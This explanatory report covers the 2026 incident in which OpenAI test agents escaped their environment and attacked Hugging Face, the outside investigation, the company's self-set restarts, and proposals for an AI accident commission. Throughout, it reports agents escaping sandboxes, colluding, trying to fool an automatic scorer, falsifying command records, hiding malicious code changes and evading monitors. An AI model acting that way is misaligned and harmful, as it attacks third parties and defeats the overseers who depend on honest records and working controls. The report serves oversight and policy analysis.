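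## 2026: the first outside investigation of a serious AI incident and the restarts that followed

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a frontier AI developer, meaning it trains the most capable AI models. It investigated the incident and let three outside researchers investigate it too. Both teams published reports on 26 August. By then OpenAI had halted some of its training and restarted part of it, on conditions it had set itself.

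The outside team resembled an accident commission, but the operator had invited it, and its job did not include judging the operator's planned repairs.

### How the outsiders came in

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the real cause, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

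Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details for others to study. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

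OpenAI promised a technical report and said its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) named the outside organisations involved. The security firm CrowdStrike would help confirm what the models had done on the two companies' networks. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control, would assess the models' behaviour.

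NASA's head was under similar pressure in 2003, and he rewrote the Columbia board's charter within three weeks. But the people pressing him included members of Congress, which controlled NASA's budget, while the executives and reporters pressing OpenAI could only embarrass the company.

### OpenAI's report on itself

OpenAI wrote the 37-page technical report itself. CrowdStrike and other advisers checked key findings and suggested changes to technology and procedures. Advisers in that position can correct mistakes but normally cannot publish a disagreement.

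The most damaging part is that OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen models communicating through a channel they were not supposed to use and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July did not know about that channel or understand what the communication meant. They had the known weakness closed, the exposed credentials removed and the affected service rebuilt, and then the tests resumed. By 8 July the models were back on the internet, and within days they were inside Hugging Face.

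OpenAI had already carried out one repair and one restart before anyone outside the company knew there was a problem, and it had repaired the wrong thing. The Kemeny Commission described a similar failure at Babcock and Wilcox, where an engineer's written warning never reached the people who needed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post it wrote "should have".

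OpenAI also admitted that it had not run its automated monitors on the tests that went wrong. These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons towards an answer. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That is probably right, but OpenAI had already studied this incident closely, so the estimate is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of failure.

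OpenAI also devised the remedies itself. They included stronger isolation for test environments, monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and more training in stopping safely when a task is impossible. When a severe alert arrives, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

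Much of this could serve as a list of bounded recommendations. An auditor could check whether a monitor is running or whether staff paused a run within half an hour, but no outside auditor had that job.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the models before the test, and that its report contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's report of 29 July, which included lines of code. Still, *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Platformer's column on the two reports, pointed out that nothing had required OpenAI to publish this much detail.

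### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to their report, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

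The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, in line with METR's policy. OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models they used for the analysis, which they estimated at about $400,000 at list prices. It also arranged conversations with staff and supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarised the terms. The agreement with OpenAI limited the inquiry to how the models behaved, reasoned and cooperated in connection with the Hugging Face attack. It excluded:

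- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI had investigated
- whether its planned remedies would be effective

The investigation also covered a narrow period. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the dates OpenAI had defined as the incident, though the formal range began on 26 June, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. That left out the first signs of trouble in May and the week after 13 July, when the models gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

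OpenAI used the outside team's work in its own analysis, but the outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm its claims. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not always independent confirmation.

Within these limits, the three investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which are AI models working through a task on their own, had been cooperating without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way of producing the test answers, which press accounts had assumed they were after. The Platformer column acknowledges having repeated this mistake since July.

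### Reading the records with AI

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used AI models, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and summarise the records. They estimated that the same model had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident.

In a passage that Platformer quotes, the investigators admitted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied to them or deliberately slanted parts of its analysis. They had not caught it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. In one case an AI summary failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to some code. When the investigators had a second AI model review the episode, its response suggested that the first had overstated how serious it was.

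Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the AI assistants sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

Some of the evidence was also unreliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately produced false records of what their commands did. The cases the investigators found were all obvious trial runs, and they saw no successful change to the underlying logs for that week. Still, unlike most air crash investigators, they had to consider whether the subject of the investigation had altered the records.

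The team also could not experiment on the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The Columbia board could test its explanation by firing foam at a wing panel, but the METR and Redwood team had to infer the agents' motives mainly from what the agents had written at the time, in transcripts that the operator supplied.

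### Was it independent?

Some readers of the report argued in online comments that these terms ruled out real independence. OpenAI had set the dates and limited the questions. It could black out passages before publication, and it can decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident. Investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason to go easy on the company, even if they are unpaid. Some critics accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent investigation while avoiding the scrutiny of a real one.

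OpenAI called the work an "independent investigation of model alignment issues", where alignment means whether AI models do what their makers intend. It did not present the work as a check on its security or its repairs.

The investigators had answered part of the charge in the report itself by listing what they could not examine. They stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they noted. Greenblatt thanked the company and called the access an "excellent precedent". METR also wanted more than it got. According to The Decoder, it had argued after the break-in that independent researchers should ideally investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's work.

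The critics are right about the arrangement, but that gives little reason to doubt the team's findings, which embarrassed the company that had let the team in. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiments suggest that readers trust an official inquiry mainly when it is critical, as this one was.

The main flaw in the terms was that they let the three examine the conduct of the models but not the conduct of managers. The Rogers Commission found out about the Thiokol engineers' objections because it was free to ask who had approved the launch. A panel limited to the booster joint would have described the joint accurately but missed the conference calls where the engineers raised those objections. At OpenAI, nobody independent could ask why the observation of late May did not shape the response in July, or who decided that the tests could resume. The public has to rely on the company's account of both.

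OpenAI may have had a decent reason for some of the restrictions, since the main model was an unreleased prototype and its workings were presumably a trade secret. That could justify redactions or a rule about who may handle the data, but it does not explain why the effectiveness of the safeguards was off limits.

If anything, the inquiry made the public question larger, whereas Kitts and Hilgartner would expect it to reduce the question to a list of repairs. In July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. After 26 August, supporters of that appeal cited the new findings as grounds for it. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a separate post that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Like Feynman's appendix on risk, this was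 a personal judgment and not a finding of the inquiry. OpenAI's report, with its list of fixes, is closer to the pattern that critics of commissions describe.

### Who decided when to restart

OpenAI stopped and restarted its work several times in 2026. None of these halts was a moratorium, since no official body imposed them.

| What stopped | OpenAI's condition for restarting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
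| Cybersecurity tests, early July | Repair the affected service | Resumed by 8 July; the attack followed |
| Training of the latest models intended for release, after the incident | Strengthen and attack-test the research systems; extend monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| The largest planned training run | Smaller trials, tested safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | Still on hold on 26 August |
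| All training, testing and tool use by the most capable models, September | Confirm that the gap was closed; carry out more attack tests | Resumed on 1 October |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. The public learned of it on 18 August, after it had ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety rules. Many tasks involving Astra stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems.

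Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the same weeks, so the company was revising the standard while deciding whether its work met it. The changes it described were stricter and took substantial computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But nobody outside the company could check whether it had met the condition of "more evidence of alignment", because OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

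The outside inquiry could not have delayed any of this. OpenAI had resumed some training before the three investigators published, and their terms of reference did not cover the remedies. The restarts in the Gulf and at Ohi did not wait for a commission either, but public officials had to approve them, whereas OpenAI could resume training without anyone else's approval.

### The second failure

On 20 September an agent that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet during a training run reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused the rest of the work on its most capable models, and reported the incident on 25 September. It was the first such escape the company had disclosed since announcing its new protections in August. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that those protections were insufficient.

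OpenAI more or less agreed. It wrote, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). North Sea oil companies also have to make a safety case, but a regulator examines theirs.

OpenAI responded much faster this time. It publicly reported the escape five days after it happened, whereas it had made no public statement about the warning signs of May for almost two months. But Transluce, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. The company had not reported any such attempt, and it had not responded to Kahn's questions about it when the article appeared.

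The condition for ending the September pause was more precise than the August ones. OpenAI would restart once it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. Teams of its AI agents carried out the attacks and found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI said it fixed them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the findings into escapes from isolated computers, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been separate.

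The restart was more than a formality, because the testing found real flaws, which is better evidence than finding none. OpenAI also barred all internet access during the training of its most advanced models. But it used its own models as the attackers and decided for itself when they had searched hard enough.

According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed both training and the internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. The halt had lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, so nobody outside the company could have objected to it for three weeks, or asked to see the test results before it happened.

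After Columbia, an outside board wrote the 15 restart conditions, and a separate task group reported before the launch that NASA had not met three of them. OpenAI wrote its own conditions, decided it had met them, and told the public afterwards.

METR and Redwood examined some of OpenAI's defences in a separate pilot review earlier in 2026 and published the results on 22 October. They found several weaknesses in an internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. An implementation monitor would have had to verify them before the weaknesses counted as closed.

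OpenAI followed the same approach in a smaller case, pausing limited internal access to a model when problems appeared and restoring limited access after testing its changes. IT Brief New Zealand quotes its argument that real use "reveals behaviors" that a company's earlier evaluations "miss". Covey made a similar argument for flying the shuttle in 2005. This is a reasonable argument for cautious restarts, but the shuttle's crew knew they were on a test flight, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test.

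On 2 November OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to attack its defences alongside its own staff. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its safeguards with a section on incident response and disclosure. Cathedral may well find weaknesses that OpenAI's teams miss, but, as with METR and Redwood in July, the company being tested chose the testers.

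Meanwhile, OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity kept finding new cases, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and leaks of ChatGPT users' private images. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the three outside investigators had examined the attack on one of them.

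## What an accident commission for AI would need

OpenAI could set the terms of the July 2026 inquiry because no law gave anyone else the right to. Since then, researchers, former officials, members of Congress and OpenAI's chief executive have proposed ways to investigate the next serious AI incident. The proposals differ mainly on whether a company would have to open its records, and to whom.

### What the law requires after an AI incident

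Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier AI developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to the think tank Brookings. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation.

The threshold for reporting is high. According to the San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers weakened the rule on hacking so that companies must report it only when it causes physical harm. Companies must also report dangerous deception by a model, unless it happens during an evaluation. The law focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

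Investigators often learn most from events that did little harm. The valve that stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977 did little damage, but a proper warning about it could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke out of an internal test. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. That was a fair reading of the law, which bases its threshold on harm.

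California's SB 53 does not require companies to admit outside investigators, and it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the attack. But because a prosecutor investigates whether a company broke the law, the company's staff have a reason to say as little as possible.

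New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A 2025 version of the bill also required reports when there was only a potential for serious harm. The July attack would have been much more likely to meet that test.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI did notify the EU about the attack. But the EU does not require an independent outside investigation, or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Zaheed Kara wrote this policy brief for GovAI, a research organisation, and published it on 18 September 2026. It recommends seven changes to the reporting rules in US states and the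 EU:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of establishing whose agent did what.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
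7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second change matters because some proposed regimes would start too late. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI is as critical to security as nuclear power and aviation, but its mandatory regime would begin only after a company deploys a model. The model that did most of the damage in July was an unreleased prototype.

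Developers object most to the first change. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, accepts reporting rules for clearly defined harms but argues that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other warning signs. Formal reports of every odd signal could indeed make the serious ones harder to notice. The House committee on the Challenger accident thought this had happened at NASA.

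Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report smaller mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for the FAA. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a similar voluntary hub for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that sets technical standards but does not punish anyone. They estimated that it would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine safety-critical industries and examines how mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

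A workable line between mandatory and voluntary reporting would depend on what an agent did, not on the damage it caused. If an agent leaves its test environment and enters somebody else's computers, the developer should have to report it, even if the agent does nothing there. A model's failed attempt to run a forbidden command could go into the voluntary system.

### Who would investigate

METR published its proposal on 28 July, a month before its own report on the attack. It wants AI companies to log incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation should establish which models misbehaved and under what conditions, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It should also trace the behaviour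 to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. A few weeks later, OpenAI's terms excluded the question of whether the remedies would work.

METR's list of the access that investigators need is more specific than anything in current law:

- permission to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the test environments themselves
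- interviews with staff
- AI tools that search the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training
- for the most thorough work, ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes

METR acknowledges that this would take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing the basic facts sooner from a narrower inquiry. But its proposal is a request that companies can refuse.

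Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pointed to the FAA and the NTSB as models at a conference on 15 September. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) quotes him as saying "Accidents are going to happen" and reports his view that the industry should learn as much as it can from each one. Aviation learns from accidents partly because airlines cannot refuse to cooperate. Mission Local reported that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) describes experts' call for a new federal investigative agency, with the warning that "luck is no substitute for the law".

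Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department official, wants Congress to appoint a temporary panel. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a commission of committee leaders, former officials, developers, public interest groups and independent experts, with six months to make a first report. It would answer four questions:

- what the federal government should do, and what abilities it lacks
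- what developers and users of AI are responsible for, and how to enforce it
- how companies, agencies and allies should share information
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

This would be a policy commission rather than an accident commission, because none of its questions is about what went wrong in a particular case. Baird cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent, but that panel spent much of its effort reconstructing the events of September 11.

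The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further and proposes a permanent regulator. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he describes a body of perhaps five members that could investigate, demand reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether it should license AI companies or take its funding from them, and he calls the whole plan preliminary.

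The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes any such body harder to protect from politics. Since then, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Sunstein thinks there may be other exceptions, but that Congress probably could not make the new commission independent. He suggests that the president publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

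Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would therefore rely on private standards and auditors. He says the big developers already have safety frameworks, internal reviews and outside testers, but nobody independent checks whether they followed their own procedures. His model is the accounting profession, which set up an international standards committee in 1973. The US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 its successor cut its ties to the industry that paid for it, and its members became full-time staff and gave up their positions at accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

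Gadinis has a good answer to the political problem, but an auditor checks whether a company met a standard, and accidents often happen because the standard missed something. Challenger's paperwork, for example, was in order on the morning of its launch. Accounting also needed more public control than this history suggests. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors. Writing to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups insisted that audits be mandatory and independent.

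The ruling weakens an investigator less than a regulator. A president who can dismiss a regulator's members can stop a rule, but an investigator mostly needs to find and publish facts. In September 2026, three months after the ruling, the NTSB was still rating the FAA's answers "unacceptable". But a president could replace the NTSB's members with more compliant ones, so an accident commission for AI should have to publish its evidence as well as its conclusions.

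### What Congress has done

Congress had passed none of the proposed federal laws on AI incidents by early December 2026, though several of the bills include some of the powers an investigator would need. A bipartisan House bill would require developers to build "kill switches" and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) and a page from Rep. Lieu's office. Companies would also have to preserve forensic records, including model weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves.

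Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on 21 July to improve the tracking of AI incidents. It had no cosponsors (AIP, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a broader measure that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its wording, the measure could remove California's and New York's reporting rules.

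Another House bill, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require outside verification of the most powerful models. Private verifiers would apply a standard set by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and report to the center at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. They would check products continuously, which might prevent some accidents, but explaining why an accident happened is a different job.

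In November, a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board, the closest proposal to an accident commission (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The proposal resembles a bill that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2023) drafted for a Cyber Safety Review Board, which would have carried out "independent and impartial reviews" of cyber incidents from inside the department. The department defends civilian networks, so it would have the same conflict of interest that led Congress to move the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation.

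Congress has also used its existing powers. Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the July attack on behalf of a subcommittee that planned an investigation, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP. A congressional inquiry can compel testimony, but its members also have to campaign for re-election and do other work. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January must be reintroduced.

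### What the NTSB's 50 recommendations show

The NTSB's inquiry into the January 2025 collision near Washington is useful for comparing a standing investigator with an ad hoc commission. The board investigated for a year and published more than 19,000 pages of evidence, 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Using a simulation, it also found that if the airliner had carried ADS-B In, a receiver that shows nearby aircraft, the crew would have been alerted 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds (NTSB, 2026).

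Congress then argued over how to require the receivers. The Senate's bill, the ROTOR Act, failed in the House by one vote in February. House committee leaders had written a rival bill, the ALERT Act, which left more to the FAA and the military. On 26 February all four members of the NTSB's board signed a letter saying they could not support the ALERT Act "in its current form". They published a line-by-line comparison of the bill with their recommendations.

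The House committees met with the board over the following weeks and rewrote their bill. In March the board announced that the new text would address its recommendations once agencies had carried it out (NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026)). A temporary commission would normally have dissolved by then, so it could hardly have done this.

But the two chambers remained deadlocked. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that on 27 July the NTSB's chair urged Congress to end the standoff. The Army finished its own investigation in May but released it only in October. It recommended the receivers for flights over busy cities, which strengthened the Senate's position, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The November deal came 22 months after the collision.

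So a standing investigator can keep pressing a recommendation and prevent lawmakers from claiming that a weaker measure satisfies it, but it cannot make them agree. An AI investigator would have a further disadvantage, because the NTSB can address recommendations to a regulator that writes binding rules, and the United States has no such regulator for AI. Most of an AI investigator's recommendations would go to the companies themselves.

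A year is also a long time in AI development. OpenAI's September halt, for example, lasted less than two weeks. An AI investigator would need the power to publish urgent findings before finishing its investigation, as the NTSB did when it warned about the helicopter route.

An ad hoc commission can bring in well-known people from outside the field, and its charge can include questions that a standing investigator normally leaves alone, such as whether an activity is worth its risks. But each new panel must find offices, staff and security clearances while the evidence disappears. The two kinds of body work better together. A standing investigator could secure the evidence in every serious case, and Congress or the president could appoint a commission for the rare disaster that raises larger questions. The investigator's staff would support the commission and afterwards monitor whether its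 recommendations are carried out.

A standing body would have enough incidents to investigate. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### Keeping the evidence

An air crash leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, but an AI incident leaves mostly computer records, which the developer can alter or delete in the ordinary course of business.

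The House bill on kill switches names model weights and telemetry (automatic records of what a system did). A full preservation order should also cover the model's exact instructions and tools, its unedited reasoning, the data and rewards used in training, the alerts from monitors, and staff messages about those alerts. These messages are the nearest equivalent to the conference calls before Challenger's launch.

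Timing is harder than scope. OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs about seven weeks before the company identified its own models as the attackers. A rule that kept records for only 30 days would have lost the earliest ones. Rebuilding a compromised service may also erase traces of how the agents got in, so developers need to copy the affected systems before they fix them, even when the problem looks minor.

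The agents may tamper with records, as they tried to in July. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. That means writing logs to storage that no agent can change and keeping a second copy outside the developer's control.

### Reproducing the behaviour

The AI equivalent of the Columbia board's foam test is to put the same model back in the same situation, but the model may respond differently each time. If it misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. The July attack also arose from contact between hundreds of agents, so replaying one agent at a time might never reproduce it.

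Ablation tests could show which part of the training caused the behaviour, but retraining a frontier model from scratch would cost far too much. Investigators would have to repeat only the last stages of training or use a smaller model, then argue that the result applies to the original. That evidence would be useful but weaker than the foam test in the Columbia investigation.

Replaying an attack is also dangerous. Investigators would need a more secure test environment than the one that failed, and any halt on using the model would have to exempt their work. A preservation order should let a company lock a model away, as OpenAI did with its prototype, as long as investigators can have it unlocked.

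### Secrecy and security

The NTSB can publish thousands of pages because an airliner's design is not very secret. An AI developer has better reasons to withhold information, since details of its training methods would help competitors and details of unrepaired security flaws would help attackers. Sunstein suggests that his regulator produce classified and public versions of its first risk report, and an accident commission could do the same with its reports.

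Who decides what to black out matters more. OpenAI had that power over the outside team's report. A commission should make those decisions itself after hearing the company's objections, and publish how many passages it removed and why. The Columbia board's agreement with Congress on witness statements is a partial precedent.

An investigator that holds secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The safest arrangement is probably to leave the model weights at the company and send investigators there. Because the company would control the building, the law has to guarantee investigators' access, hours and equipment in advance.

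### Depending on the developer, and on AI

Financial dependence is the easiest kind to remove. OpenAI paid for AI use in the July inquiry, but that would be a small expense for a government, and even for METR, which announced in mid-August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Expertise is harder to replace, because much of it is in the companies under investigation. A workable model is the NTSB's party system, which lets company engineers check the facts but keeps them out of the analysis. The same rule would have to apply to employees of rival developers, who know the technology but may benefit if a competitor is embarrassed.

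No team can read all the records of a large incident, so investigators will depend on AI tools, including models that might favour the agents they are examining. They can measure how far to trust those tools:

- Use models from at least two developers, and compare their summaries.
- Hide invented episodes of misconduct among the records, and count how many the tools find.
- Have people read a random sample of what the tools marked as harmless.

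If people read 300 such records and find no misconduct, they can be about 95% confident that the tools missed it in fewer than 1% of them. But the agents in July exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 1% of those would be more than 700. None of this would work well if the tools and the agents both hid their intentions in ways people could not recognise.

### Competitors, and what counts as a restart

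When NASA grounded the shuttle, no other American agency was ready to fly one. If one AI developer stops, its rivals continue, so the developer loses business and the halt may not make anyone safer. That gives the company a reason to hide the next incident. Wiener also points out that open models, many of them from overseas, are already freely available, and no American commission could recall them.

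Restart conditions could apply to a type of work instead of a company. If agents escaped because of a common testing method, every developer that uses the method should have to stop and check it. A court blocked the Interior Department's first drilling ban for lack of evidence about other rigs, so an AI commission would need evidence from several developers and a mandate to question them all. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their agents gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, which suggests the evidence may exist. Diplomats would have to negotiate any agreements with other countries, above all China.

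A restart is also hard to define. Everyone could see a shuttle launch, but a developer can resume a training run out of sight in a private data centre. The developer might resume testing but not training, or keep the faulty model switched off and continue with a successor trained on the same data. A useful definition would cover any training, testing, internal use or release of the model involved, and of any model that shares its training methods. Inspectors could check compliance against records of computing use, since large training runs need a lot of computing power.

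### A model charge

Suppose that AI agents escape from a developer's internal test and shut down a hospital group's scheduling systems for two days. Ambulances have to go to other hospitals, but nobody dies. Congress has already created a standing investigator and given the commerce secretary the power to halt AI development after a serious incident. The president and the leaders of both parties in Congress appoint a commission with this charge.

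| Subject | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Task | Establish what the agents did, why they did it, and which decisions by staff and managers allowed it. Do not decide legal liability. |
| Period | Start with the first sign of related behaviour, whenever it occurred. The developer may not set the dates. |
| Members | Appoint nine people with no financial ties to a frontier AI developer in the past three years. Include at least two qualified critics of the industry. Congress pays, and the standing investigator supplies the staff. |
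| Powers | Compel documents and testimony from any frontier AI developer. Run the models involved and search their training data. |
| Evidence | The developer must keep all weights, logs, training records and staff messages, and give the standing investigator a sealed copy of the logs today. |
| Halt | The developer must stop all training, testing and use of the models involved, and of successors that share their training methods. Work for the Commission may continue. |
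| Reports | Publish the basic facts in 30 days, the final restart conditions in 60 and the full report in 180. The Commission decides what to black out. |
| Restart conditions | Before work resumes: (1) the Commission has reproduced the behaviour or explained why it cannot; (2) the developer has closed the escape route, and testers it did not choose have looked for others; (3) monitors cover every run, and a named person can stop one at once; (4) other developers have checked for the same fault. |
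| Refusal | If no available repair would make the work acceptably safe, say so and recommend that the halt continue. |
| Later reforms | Within a year, the developer moves its safety staff outside the teams whose work they check, with a separate budget. Congress considers any changes to the law that the Commission recommends. |
| Monitor | The standing investigator reports publicly on each condition before the commerce secretary lifts the halt, and every six months afterwards for five years. The developer may not grade itself. |
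| Follow-up | The Commission meets again two years after the restart, with the same powers and 60 days, and reports which reforms still work. |

The deadlines would be tight. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so the commission might have to write its restart conditions before it fully understood the cause. The commerce secretary answers to the president, who might want the halt to end. But the secretary would have to lift the halt in public, with the monitor's report already published.

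None of the five earlier commissions had a set date to return. The follow-up is meant to check the organisational reforms, which nobody can properly test on the day of a restart. It would achieve little without funding, so Congress should set aside the money when it appoints the commission.

### Would it mainly license continuation?

A sceptic could read this charge as a procedure for restarting, because it assumes that the developer will resume work and that the commission's job is to list the conditions. The activity resumed after all five earlier accident commissions, and a certificate from a respected panel could give an AI company more legitimacy than its own assurances would. The aviation model would understandably appeal to Altman, who expects accidents and wants to learn from them.

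Learning from accidents also requires that society survive them. Even a terrible air crash kills a limited number of people, and what investigators learn makes later flights safer. The coalition that wrote to the Senate believes advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". If it is right, some accidents would leave nothing to restart, and investigating them afterwards would be the wrong safeguard.

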